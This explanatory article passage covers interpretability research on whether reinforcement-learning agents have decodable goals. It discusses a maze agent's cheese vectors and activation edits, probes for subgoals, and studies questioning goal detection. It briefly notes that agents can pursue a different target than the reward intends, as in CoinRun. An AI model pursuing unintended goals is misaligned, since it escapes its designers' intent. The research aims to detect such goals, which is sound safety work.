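The agent was harder to redirect in larger mazes and when the target was far from its usual route to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right anyway. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must also process the cheese's position outside these channels.

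### Hiding the cheese or wanting it less?

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

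Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image. The same vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. This suggests that the edit hides cheese at a particular place rather than weakening a general desire for cheese. Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations, but the channels could equally be called a map of where the cheese is. The cheese is a goal because the rest of the network tends to turn that position into a route towards it.

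### From a readout to a goal

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a maze agent pursues cheese. The evidence could build up like this:

1. A probe recovers the position of the cheese. The agent state contains this fact, whatever the agent does with it.
2. The value estimate rises when cheese is near. The agent predicts more reward there, but its policy may still lead elsewhere, as it did at the permeable wall in CoinRun.
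3. The researcher moves the cheese away from the corner, and the agent follows it more often than an agent that can't see cheese would. Now its behaviour steers towards the cheese, at least in mazes like these.
4. The researcher leaves the picture unchanged and edits the encoded position, and the agent goes to the edited position. This shows that the agent uses that encoding to steer, just as the Sokoban interventions showed that an agent followed its encoded plan.

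*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probes a network trained to predict goal-directed behaviour without being told the goals. The probes' accuracy at identifying the current subgoal rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle of the network. This shows that a network can learn to encode unlabelled subgoals, but a probe score is only evidence of the first kind.

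*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probes language models for representations relevant to their goals, without assuming a particular reward function. This lets researchers judge an agent's behaviour against its own beliefs about the environment as well as against the facts. This matters because an agent that walks to the wrong square may have the wrong goal, or the right goal and a mistaken belief about where the target is.

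### One goal or a bundle of habits?

Mini and colleagues conclude that their network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. A more sceptical view is that it has no goals, only habits that particular situations trigger, such as heading up and right, or turning towards cheese when it appears nearby. When the researchers added the corner vector and subtracted the cheese vector, they got both effects at once, which is consistent with either view.

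But these habits would have to be quite sophisticated. Each maze is new, so the agent can't reach the corner by repeating a fixed series of moves, and changing one activation can redirect its whole route. A habit of finding a way through an unfamiliar maze to a particular place is hard to distinguish from a goal.

An agent can have a single, stable set of preferences even if its choices depend on context. Suppose an agent values cheese at 10 and the corner at 9, and discounts both by 5% per step. A corner ten steps away is worth 5.4, while cheese is worth 7.7 at five steps and 3.6 at 20, so the agent goes to the cheese when it is near and ignores it when it is far. To test this explanation, researchers could keep the number of steps constant and change only the straight-line distance to the cheese. This agent's choice would stay the same, but the choice might change if it came from a habit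 triggered by seeing cheese nearby.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and questions whether there is a goal to decode. Researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but could not train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. They argue that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable trace.

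However, they looked for a common pattern in the raw weights of many simple classifiers, not agents. Mini and colleagues looked at the activations of one agent and could move the cheese to see which activations changed with its position. Their success doesn't mean that the same channels, or a detector trained on them, would locate the cheese in another network.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether an agent's training history can be used to predict what it will pursue in new environments. The researchers trained agents with more than 100 procedures and tested each agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Such tests need no decoder, but they can distinguish two goals only if those goals lead to different behavior in the chosen environments.
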